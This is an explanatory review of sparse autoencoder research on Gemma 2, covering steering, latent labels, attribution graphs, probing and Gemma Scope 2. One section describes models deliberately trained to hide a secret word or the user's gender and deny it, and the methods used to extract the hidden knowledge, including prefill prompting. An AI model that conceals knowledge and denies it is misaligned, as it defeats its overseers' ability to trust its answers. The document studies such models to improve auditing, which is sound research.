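At the strictest threshold, removing latents with low output scores raised the average number of listed tokens per steered text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Even the lowest threshold the researchers describe in detail, 0.01, excluded about 60% of latents. This test favours the output score because both measure whether steering produces the same 20 tokens.

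Their rerun of AxBench on the 9B model is more independent, since the judge looked for the concept in the label.

| Latents included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The researchers describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the original result, but part of it appeared before they removed any latents. At layer 31, the unfiltered score was already 2.8 times the original, a gap they suggest could be due to different instructions or an unstable judge. Filtering raised that score by only another 21%, compared with 86% at layer 20.

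The filtered averages also cover only the latents that passed, whereas the other methods had to cover all 500 concepts. A user who wants a particular concept may learn from the filter only that the latent labelled for it is no use. Even the best filtered score was about half that of prompting. The result still shows that a quick test of a latent's effect is a better guide to steering than its label alone.

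Visitors can do a rough version of this test by steering with a neutral prompt such as "In my experience," and checking whether the words in the page's top logits appear before the text breaks down.

A second reply to AxBench uses more supervision. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that SAEs came close to LoRA's score when a supervised pipeline selected and labelled the latents. LoRA itself scored well below prompting. The parts of the pipeline based only on interpretability also found latents that were "surprisingly causal" of their labels, which suggests that the dictionaries contain more useful directions than AxBench found. However, SAEs were attractive for steering partly because they needed no labelled examples, and a supervised pipeline gives up that advantage.

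### What the weights show

Liu and Deng tried to work out what latents do from the weights alone, without sample text or an explainer. They studied Gemma Scope's residual stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including the 16,384-latent ones for the 9B model. For each latent, they calculated which input tokens match its encoder, which output tokens its direction promotes, and how the direction would affect the next layer's attention.

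The researchers called a latent "semantic" if its promoted tokens formed a coherent group. The top ten tokens had to be similar in spelling and have similar vectors in the model, and the scores had to be concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of latents in each layer of the 2B model and 26% in the 9B model passed. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs, which the researchers set at the median of one layer. The figure for the 9B model ranged from 50% with looser cutoffs to 10% with stricter ones. The pattern across layers changed much less, with more semantic latents near the beginning and end of the model than in the middle.

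The high share in early layers seems to conflict with the low output scores that Arad and colleagues found there. A likely explanation is that Gemma uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score output tokens. An early latent that detects "primary" can have "primary" in its top logits just because its direction resembles that word's vector. A coherent list of promoted words on an early latent's page may therefore describe what the latent detects instead of what it makes the model output.

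Liu and Deng tested the effect of up to 100 semantic latents from each of eight layers of the 9B model. They ran the model on each latent's top passage from Neuronpedia, up to the token where the latent fires most strongly, then set the latent to zero. This changed the score of the token the latent promotes most by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Zeroing a non-semantic latent that fired at the same place and had a direction of similar length changed that token's score by less than 0.05.

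That comparison is somewhat biased against the second latent, since there was little reason to expect it to affect the word the first one promotes most. But the semantic latents also changed the model's whole set of next-token probabilities much more. This is good evidence that the words they promote reflect something the model uses on real text, at least where the latents fire most strongly.

Other latents mainly affect attention. Liu and Deng calculated how each latent's direction would distribute attention if every latent in the dictionary competed for it. In at least one attention head, 54% of latents in the 9B model would give at least 95% of their attention to ten others, compared with 40% of latents in the 2B model. At every layer tested in the 9B model, zeroing such a latent on real passages changed the next layer's attention more than zeroing a matched latent did in at least 98%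 of pairs.

A latent of this kind changes which earlier tokens the model draws on and may not promote any particular word or topic, so the result of steering probably depends on what the prompt contains. A label such as "legal text" could accurately describe where the latent fires without helping a user predict what turning it up will do.

### Discovery scores and interventions

Researchers often find latents by running many prompts and scoring how closely each latent's activation tracks a behaviour, such as answering correctly. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) examines whether changing the latents that score highly affects the behaviour. The study does not test labels, but labels based on top activations also depend on when a latent fires.

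In a small example from the paper, a model has two internal numbers that are always equal on real prompts, and its output depends only on the second. The first number therefore predicts the output perfectly, but increasing it alone does not change the output. Observation cannot reveal this, because the two numbers differ only when someone intervenes. The researchers prove more generally that, without further assumptions about the model, observed activations and outputs do not determine the size or even the direction of an intervention's effect.

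They propose using gradients instead. If *F* is the log-probability of the correct answer, the effect of a small steering step is approximately

$$F(h + \alpha d) - F(h) \approx \alpha\,d^{\top}\nabla F(h)$$

The gradient ∇*F* measures how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each coordinate, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every latent.

The Gemma experiments used two residual-stream dictionaries, one with 16,384 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and one with 131,072 latents at layer 22 of Gemma 2 9B. The prompts covered tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. For each latent, the researchers fitted a linear probe that predicts the model's answer from the latent's value, then compared the probe's predictions with the real effects of interventions.

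For the latents with the largest probe coefficients, those coefficients overstated the effect of small steering steps by a typical factor of about 270 on the 2B model and 400 on the 9B model. When single latents were set to zero, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% of cases on the 2B model and 93% on the 9B model, compared with 22% and 17% for the probe.

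The probe's figures look worse than guessing, partly because of how the study counts them. The probe uses only the last token of the prompt. If a latent fires earlier but not on the last token, the probe predicts no change, and the study counts that prediction as wrong. The low score reflects many missed effects as well as wrong directions.

In one example, the 9B model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a discovery method ranked first raised this only to 0.353. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations much less. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it is not evidence of how often such cases occur.

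Their broader comparison gave a similar result. For each of nine tasks on each Gemma model, they looked for the latent with the largest steering response among those the discovery method had selected. At a step equal to the latent's maximum activation, the gradient ranked that latent first in four of nine tasks on both models, while the discovery score ranked it first in none.

Gradients are also unreliable for predicting the effect of strong steering, so a user who wants to know that effect still has to test it. At five times the maximum activation, the prediction was off by more than half for most of the selected latents. Demos often need a large push to produce a visible change. Even adding a full maximum activation at the last token of the prompt changed the model's top answer only 8% of the time on the 2B model and 5% on the 9B model.

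Combining latents does not solve the problem of choosing which ones to steer with. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), whose experiments include Gemma 2 2B, found that none of the methods it tested improved steadily as they steered with more of their top-ranked latents. Past a certain number, latents with little or negative effect began to outweigh the useful ones.

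### What a striking demo shows

When a visitor turns up the "hair" latent and Gemma starts writing about hair, that is direct evidence that this direction, at this strength, pushes the model towards the word. A label based on top activations can't provide such evidence.

The steering demo is poor evidence of when the latent fires. The "hair" latent had an input score of 0, meaning none of its strongest activations in the sample were on the words it promotes. Someone who relied on the demo and used the latent to find text that mentions hair could get very bad results. The latent might fire on the words that usually come before "hair", but the demo doesn't show whether it does.

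A demo also doesn't establish that the model normally uses the latent in this way. A useful first check is to compare the steering strength with the highest activation on the feature page. If the effect appears only at several times that value, the model is in a state it may never reach by itself. A better check is to set the latent to zero on passages where it fires and see whether the concept becomes less likely, as Liu and Deng did.

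Demos can also make a label look more accurate than it is, because people share the striking ones and a reader who already knows the label will tend to notice words that fit it. To reduce this problem, a user could run a blind test. They would continue ten neutral prompts while steering with the chosen latent and with each of two others, then ask someone to pick the continuation that best fits the label for each prompt. Someone guessing would get seven or more right only about 2% of the time, but anyone who tested 100 latents this way should expect about two to reach that score by luck.

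For latent 4897, such a test could show whether the label about doubt or the one about errors better describes its effect. Its top logits fit the label about errors, and they are a plausible guide to steering because the latent is fairly late in the model, at layer 28 of 42. Even if the label about errors does describe the effect of steering, the label about doubt could still better describe the text on which the latent fires.

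## Which research hypotheses came from browsing, and how did they fare?

None of three well-documented lines of research on Gemma 2 began with someone noticing a latent on Neuronpedia. One started from a computed ranking of latents, one from an earlier finding about another model, and one from secrets the researchers had planted. Researchers mostly used Neuronpedia later, for graphs, top activations and labels. Several of the hypotheses held up in interventions on the model, though often only when the interventions were strong.

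In principle, browsing leads to a finding in three steps. A user notices a latent, states a falsifiable hypothesis about it, and tests the hypothesis by changing the latent's activation on prompts other than those that suggested it. Many observations are never tested this way. For example, Lin's automatic labelling method labelled one transcoder latent "say 8", but Lin did not report checking whether increasing the latent's activation makes Gemma write "8".

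### Latents for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for latents that signal whether Gemma 2 can recall facts about an entity. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

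They then recorded which Gemma Scope latents fired on the last token of each name. A latent's separation score for unknown names is

$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

where each *f* is the share of names on which the latent fires. A latent that fires on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.75. The researchers took each latent's lowest score across the four types of name and chose the latent with the highest result, so a latent that worked only for films would lose. They also excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of ordinary tokens.

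In Gemma 2 2B, the best latent for unknown names fired on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song. The best latent for known names fired on LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". The researchers barely used Neuronpedia to find these latents, apart from using the sparsity versions of the autoencoders available on the site.

To test whether the latents affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. Turning up the unknown-name latent made the model refuse nearly every time. For comparison, they also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. Turning up the known-name latent reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model made up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had previously declined.

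The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so the model was in a state it would probably never reach on its own. A second experiment avoided this problem by altering every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-name direction. Refusals dropped sharply, which is better evidence that the chat model normally uses the direction, although other computations may use it too.

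They also proposed a mechanism involving attention heads that retrieve facts about a name. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and steering with the unknown-name latent reduced that attention even when the name was known.

The results partly carried over to new data and models. On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name latents fired more often and the known-name latents less often. Steering had weaker effects on Gemma 2 9B and on Llama 3.1 8B, for which the researchers used a different set of SAEs. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku also found a mechanism that inhibits hallucination. That supports the general idea, but the work did not test Gemma's latents.

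The latents might track how familiar a name looks rather than whether the model can recall facts about it. The unknown-name latent also fired on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Famous names that the model gets wrong and obscure names that it gets right would help separate the two explanations, but dropping names that fell between known and unknown probably removed many of these cases.

Neuronpedia contributed more to a second finding in the same study. In Gemma 2B IT, a chat model from the generation before Gemma 2, one latent tended to activate differently before wrong answers than before right ones. Its AUROC was 73.2, which means that it would correctly rank a random pair of one wrong and one right answer about 73% of the time. The researchers then looked at its top-activating passages on Neuronpedia, which included one about a fire whose cause "remains under investigation" and one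 about a patient whose condition "was not disclosed". These passages suggested that the latent had to do with missing information. The latent came from a dictionary outside Gemma Scope, but the researchers found similar latents in Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B-IT.

### How an attribution graph works

Neuronpedia has a larger role in research with attribution graphs, which show how latents influence each other and the output on one prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public version of the software for making these graphs on 29 May 2025. Anthropic fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the software, and Decode Research added it to Neuronpedia. The first Gemma graphs used Gemma Scope's transcoders.

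Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the process:

1. Transcoders stand in for the model's MLP layers. "Error nodes" account for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.
2. The program runs the prompt and freezes the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values on that prompt.
3. It picks the output tokens to explain. These are the ten most likely, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability.
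4. For each output token and latent, it works backwards to calculate how much every earlier node contributed directly.
5. It removes nodes and connections with little influence on the output.
6. A person examines the remaining latents, groups those with similar roles into "supernodes", and names the groups.

Freezing the attention and rescaling makes step 4 exact, because a latent's input becomes a simple sum:

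$$z_j = \sum_i a_i\,w_{ij} + \text{constant}$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the strength of an earlier node and *w*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly its direction feeds into latent *j*. If a Dallas latent fires at 4 and its connection to a Texas latent is 0.5, it adds 2 to the Texas latent's input.

Labels play a role only at step 6. Neuronpedia shows a latent's label when a user hovers over its node, so the label influences which nodes people keep and what they call them. A wrong label doesn't change any number in the graph, but it can still lead to a wrong explanation.

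### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known example is the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Anthropic had already found in Claude models that latents for Texas were active between Dallas and Austin, as if the model first worked out the state and then its capital. Hanna and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. The hypothesis therefore came from work on another model, and the graph was a way to check it. Lindsey and colleagues also found shortcuts in Gemma that ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

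Hanna and colleagues labelled the latents by hand. In their public graph, they put latent 5943 from layer 21 in a group called "capital cities / say a capital city". The layer and number match the Gemma Scope latent that Lin's automatic method had labelled "cities". The human label is more useful for this prompt because it describes what the latent does there.

To test the role of the Texas latents, the researchers made a second graph with Oakland in place of Dallas and found latents for California. They then ran a reworded Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas latents' activations by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their original values.

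| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 30.3% |
| San | Not in the top five | 11.2% |
| Texas | 4.1% | Not in the top five |

This is good evidence that these latents can determine which state's capital Gemma names. It is weaker evidence of how much Gemma normally relies on them, because the changes were large and the shortcuts could also produce "Austin". A gentler test would be to set the Texas latents to zero and measure how far the probability of "Austin" falls.

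Gemma Scope's role in this example is also uncertain. Hanna and colleagues write that they used a dictionary of 2.5 million latents that they had trained themselves, but the latent numbers in the linked graph appear to be Gemma Scope's. Their other example clearly used Gemma Scope. In a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, they set the latents for Spanish to −2 times their original values, and the continuation changed from "baloncesto en la NBA" to "basket for the Boston Celtics". They show only one continuation with the intervention and one without, so the example does not show how often the change occurs.

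An attribution graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an execution trace. It can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not how the model adds numbers in general. The graph also can't show why the model moved information from one token to another, because the attention patterns are frozen. In many graphs, error nodes carry so much of the influence that researchers can't trace the important steps.

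### Grouping latents automatically

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports that an experienced person takes about two hours to read an attribution graph by hand. Birardi and Paulo automated the grouping of latents for Gemma 2 2B. Their program gets a graph from Neuronpedia, has a language model write four or five short prompts about the concepts involved, and measures how each latent responds to them.

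One latent seemed to fire on "is" in the Dallas prompt. On the new prompts, it also fired on "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so the program named it "Say (capital)". The program uses fixed rules to give each latent a role and a name, then groups latents that share both. The names come from these prompts, not from Neuronpedia's labels, so the site contributed its graphs and its ability to run latents on new text.

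For the Dallas prompt, the program put 458 of 1,182 latents into eight groups. Birardi and Paulo compared the result with the public human-annotated graph on two scores, replacement and completeness. Replacement is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that passes through the grouped latents. Completeness is the share of the influence on the simplified graph's nodes that comes from grouped latents, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output.

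| Grouping | Latents | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 458 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Human | 21 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The automatic version kept about 22 times as many latents, which should raise both scores even if the names are poor. The two graphs may also use different dictionaries, since Birardi and Paulo worked with the 2.5-million-latent one.

Their swap experiments are a better test of the names. The researchers suppressed the latents grouped under one state's names and strengthened those for Texas, then checked whether Gemma's answer changed to Austin. The swap to Texas worked for 40 of the 49 other states with automatic groups and for 38 with human ones. Random sets with the same number of latents at each layer never worked. Choosing the most influential latents, regardless of their names, worked for at most six states.

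Across all 2,450 pairs of states, the automatic groups redirected the answer 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random sets. The rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked. The random sets got the same search, so the comparison is fair, but someone who tried a single setting would probably succeed less often. The experiments cover only English questions that require two facts, and the researchers did not measure how much the results depend on their rules' cutoffs.

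Other researchers have automated the grouping differently. *ADAG* (2026) groups units that have similar causes and effects across several prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to group the 50 most influential latents first and then add the rest in batches. The language model is instructed to separate latents that represent a concept from those that make the model being studied say it, and to leave weakly related latents ungrouped.

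### Recovering a secret word

In the third line of research, the researchers knew the correct answer in advance. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each gave hints about one secret word, such as "smile" or "moon", but never said it. The word did not appear in the training data, so the model had to infer it from example hints.

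The researchers then tried to recover the words. Their SAE method applied a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 32 and ranked the latents by average activation over the model's reply. A simpler method, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to find which words score highest there. They tested each method on ten prompts per model, or ten in each of four categories for the adversarial prompts.

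| Method | Found the word at least once | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after three rounds of hints | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE, top latent | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% | 35% |
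| SAE, top five latents | 55% | 35% |

The SAE did no better than the logit lens on any measure, and a language model that only read the hints did much better than either. The gap between 55% and 75% is only four models out of 20. The top-five rows allow up to 50 candidates per model, so they are not directly comparable with results from methods that make one guess per prompt.

The SAE method also had an advantage because, before the test, the researchers identified by hand the latent that best matched each secret word, such as latent 9936 for "smile". The method succeeded if that latent ranked high enough. An investigator who didn't know the word would have to recognise it from the labels or top activations of the strongest latents. The experiment therefore shows that a latent for the secret is often among the most active, but not that someone browsing would have found the secret.

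A follow-up tested the labels more directly. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, gave a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, the job of guessing what a version of Gemma 2 9B was hiding. Some versions concealed a word, and others had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it. The guesser received either Neuronpedia's labels for selected latents or the tokens most similar to the latents' directions. The researchers selected latents with the score

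$$\text{score} = \bar{a} \times \log\frac{1}{d}$$

where *ā* is the latent's average activation at chosen tokens and *d* is its activation density from Neuronpedia. This favours rare latents. With natural logarithms, a latent with an average activation of 2 and a density of 0.01% scores 18.4, while one with an average of 4 and a density of 10% scores only 9.2.

Information from the SAEs generally helped the guesser when the model with hidden knowledge was answering ordinary questions. The same method did not help with the original Gemma, which had no secret, and sometimes made the guesses worse. This suggests that the useful information came from the hidden knowledge and not from the questions. Tokens helped more than labels. The researchers note that labels are broader and that their usefulness depends heavily on their quality.

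Simpler methods again did better. Starting the model's answer with words that prompted it to reveal the secret, or having it write the user's side of the conversation, succeeded more than 90% of the time in the gender experiment. The same was true for a version of Llama that hid an encoded instruction. When the guesser asked directly for the secret word, almost no method worked, partly because a model can refuse without internally representing the word.

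The follow-up also corrects an earlier draft, in which the researchers had trained the models that hid a word or a gender without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made the methods that read those activations "unrealistically effective" for the secret word. The May study does not mention mixing in unrelated conversations, so its SAE and logit lens results may also be too high.

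### Discovering concepts and acting on them

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offer a general explanation for such mixed results. They argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that a researcher could not have named beforehand, and less useful for acting on concepts the researcher already has in mind. For example, a researcher who wants to detect mentions of dogs or steer a model to write about a bridge already knows the concept, but one who asks what makes people click on a headline has yet to find it.

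They give two reasons why SAEs lose on known concepts. An SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation, so a detector trained on the original has at least as much information to use. For steering, chat models are already good at following a request in the prompt. An SAE does provide a list of candidate concepts when nobody knows what to ask for, which neither trained detectors nor prompting can do.

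Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can have people or a language model mark every headline about protests, then test the idea without the latent. The test would be sound even if the latent had missed half of those headlines, perhaps because of absorption, whereas a detector that missed half of them would fail.

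The Gemma studies support parts of this argument. Attribution graphs fit it best, because researchers don't have to specify the intermediate concepts in advance, and a graph can reveal details like the direct path from Dallas to Austin. But researchers had already found the main result, the Texas step, in Claude.

Ferrando and colleagues' work falls between the two categories. They specified the contrast between known and unknown names before they searched, but they did not know whether one latent would cover players, films, cities and songs, or whether it would affect refusals. The latents then worked for steering. This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues, because the negative results concern SAEs losing to simpler methods, and Ferrando and colleagues compared their latents with random ones. A fairer comparison would be with the difference between average activations on unknown and known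 names, the simple method that beat SAEs at steering in AxBench.

The secret-word experiments are the hardest for Peng and colleagues to explain. The investigator does not know the secret, so finding it is a discovery task, yet simpler methods matched or beat the SAE. They could argue that the investigator already knew the secret was a single word, which suits the logit lens and a guessing model. A hidden goal that no single word describes would better test whether SAEs have an advantage.

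Claims about a model's internals are also harder to check without the latent. People can mark which headlines mention protests by reading them, but to find out whether Gemma recognises a name, researchers have to test the model's answers or intervene on the model. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their distinction may be too strong, and that some researchers consider steering and other uses of known concepts more important.

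### Dead ends that nobody publishes

A striking latent is more likely to become a paper than a meaningless one, so published cases overstate how often browsing leads to a real finding. The same selection problem arises within a single study, where it is easier to handle. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and one dictionary of 16,384 latents per layer gives about 426,000 candidates. If every latent fired at random on half of all names, the best separation score in a test of 100 known and 100 unknown names would still be about 0.32, even though the true value for every latent is zero. Ferrando and colleagues guarded against this by keeping separate names for testing and by trying new songs.

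New data cannot correct for studies that were never published. Lindsey and colleagues report that Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs by the time of their review, but researchers have described only a handful in detail. Some of the rest were probably casual experiments, and others may have produced no useful findings. By default, the site's menus list featured graphs from the software's developers and from Anthropic, so visitors see successful examples first.

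Some researchers disclose that they selected their examples or that some attempts failed. In their follow-up, Cywiński and colleagues describe the examples in one figure as "cherry-picked for clarity" and provide more in an appendix. Birardi and Paulo report the low success rate for painters and name five states whose capitals were hard to reach. These disclosures help readers judge each study, but they don't show how many ideas fail overall.

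Researchers could estimate that rate by drawing 100 saved graphs at random and writing a testable explanation for each before running any intervention. The result would include the graphs with no clear explanation and the explanations that failed. A similar study could start from randomly chosen feature pages and use random latents of similar strength as controls.

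## Are dictionary latents still the right thing to browse?

Dictionary latents are still a good source of hypotheses, but researchers now have less reason to treat them as the concepts a model uses. Dictionaries of different sizes give different lists of latents, and simple classifiers usually match or beat latents at detecting concepts that researchers specify in advance. Google DeepMind gave SAE research lower priority in March 2025. Other groups have since argued for studying a model's own neurons or for translating its activations directly into words, and Neuronpedia now hosts tools for both.

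### A wider dictionary gives a different list

An ideal list of a model's concepts would be unique, complete and made up of items that can't be broken down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such a list canonical and tests whether SAEs find one.

To check for completeness, they moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. Suppose the smaller dictionary leaves an error **e** on some activation, and the added latent fires with strength *f* along a direction **d** of length 1. The squared error becomes

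$$\|e - f d\|^2 = \|e\|^2 - 2f\,(e \cdot d) + f^2$$

This improves the reconstruction only if **e** · **d** is greater than *f*/2, meaning the smaller dictionary missed enough of what the latent represents. A latent that repeats what the smaller dictionary already covers makes the reconstruction worse.

Most of their tests used GPT-2 Small. When they compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one (43%) had no close match in the smaller one. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". Whenever it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger dictionary's. Someone who searched only the smaller dictionary could wrongly conclude that GPT-2 doesn't represent the phrase.

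Many of the other latents repeated known information in narrower pieces or new combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and shape, so two fire on a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so only one fires. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even though the model uses six concepts.

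To test whether real latents are combinations of this kind, the researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. This SAE rebuilds each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

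The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein. There is less evidence on Gemma because Leask and colleagues tried stitching on only two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They are unsure whether canonical units exist and advise researchers to try several widths. On Neuronpedia, that means repeating a search in another dictionary before deciding that a concept is missing or that the model represents it as a particular set of parts.

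Changing the width may not be enough. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

### Probes on known concepts

If latents match a model's concepts, a classifier that uses a few well-chosen latents should do well, especially when training data is scarce or misleading. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Its SAE probes were classifiers that used the 16 or 128 Gemma Scope latents whose average activations differed most between the two answers. The paper compared them with five standard kinds of classifier that used the raw activations.

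For each task, the researchers chose the best standard classifier on one set of examples and scored it on another. They repeated this with SAE probes among the options, to measure what SAEs would add for someone who already had the other tools. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes did not improve the average score when training data was scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. SAE probes also had no overall advantage over logistic regression, one of the standard classifiers, when some training labels were wrong.

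On 60 of the tasks, the researchers let SAE probes use each latent's strongest activation anywhere in the text instead of only its activation on the last token. This raised the share of tasks where SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when a standard probe could also use the whole text.

Their examples also show how a sensible label can fail. Latent 122774, in a dictionary of about 131,000, is labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms. It separated English texts with and without the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase. Another latent was more useful than its label suggested. GPT-4o had labelled latent 50817 "names of researchers and scientific authors", but it identified items related to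 Italy with an AUC of 0.989.

Google DeepMind's own team, including Smith and Rajamanoharan, studied one safety task in more depth, detecting harmful intent in requests to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks not seen in training. Some test prompts contained harmful text but made an innocent request, such as listing synonyms for the text's key words.

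A linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.999 on the new prompts. Single latents did much worse and could not even fit the training examples. Combinations of up to about 20 latents did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. The team had expected the opposite, since a probe with fewer inputs should have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

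The SAE's reconstruction was also missing some of the useful information. When a linear probe used the reconstruction instead of the original activation, its AUC was 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones. On the new prompts, it ranked a harmless request above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs, compared with about 0.1% for the original probe.

### Is probing a fair test?

Sam Marks, a researcher who had used SAEs to remove bias from classifiers, objected that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten a linear probe. A linear probe learns from labelled examples of the exact concept being tested, whereas an SAE is trained without labels showing which concepts matter. Marks thought a fairer test would let people read the latents and decide which ones a probe may use.

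Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this. They asked OpenAI's o1 to rank eight latents by how relevant their labels were to a task, then dropped the less relevant ones. On two of the three tasks, this raised the AUC on unfamiliar text slightly, by 0.024 and 0.052. The latents themselves were still a bigger problem than the choice among them.

Another participant in the discussion with Marks pointed out that a latent might represent the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the benchmark's definition. Such a latent would do badly on the benchmark but could better predict whether the model will refuse a request. The probing studies did not test this. They are strong evidence against using Gemma Scope latents as detectors when labelled examples are available, but weaker evidence against using them for discovery, which Peng and colleagues defend.

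The studies also found latents useful for spotting flaws in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of their best latents for detecting harmful intent seemed to respond to question marks. Only their harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by checking the punctuation. They corrected the data before training the final probes, so the winning linear probe had already benefited from SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where AI texts more often ended with a full stop.

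Kantamneni and Engels's standard probes could find the same flaw with more effort. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say Neuronpedia's existing pages made the work considerably easier. They also expect their alternative to miss a flaw that is only the second or third strongest pattern in the data, while a list of latents would show several patterns separately.

### Why DeepMind still released a second suite

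Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give fundamental SAE research lower priority. They found the probing results disheartening but not decisive. Other groups had also reported poor results, including the steering scores in AxBench, and the list of known problems, such as absorption and missing concepts, was growing. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and that the field had probably invested too much in them, but still expected them to be useful for investigating strange model behaviour.

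Nine months later, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2. The two decisions are compatible, because the team had lost interest mainly in designing better SAEs, and other researchers were still using the ones it had made. McDougall and colleagues say they released the suite in response to a surge of work that used SAEs to trace how models do complex tasks. They hoped people would use it to study circuits, jailbreaks and hidden goals, but were "less excited" about new SAE designs. They also asked others to look for tasks on which SAEs could be compared with simple methods.

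That month, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* said that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team would judge its methods by measurable progress on practical problems.

Gemma Scope 2 tries to repair one of the known defects, absorption, with Matryoshka training. Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors that remain when the SAE uses only the first *m* latents, for several values of *m*:

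$$L_{\text{rec}} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|_2^2$$

The "starts with S" latent, which stopped firing on "short", shows why this should help. Suppose that this latent is among the first latents and the latent for "short" comes later. On the word "short", the activation is **p** + **c**, where **p** stands for the first letter and **c** for the word, and the two directions are perpendicular with length 1. The first group's squared error is 1 if the general latent fires, because the group rebuilds **p**, and 2 if it doesn't, because the group rebuilds nothing. The later latent, which is outside the first group, can't reduce this error, so training favors keeping the general latent active.

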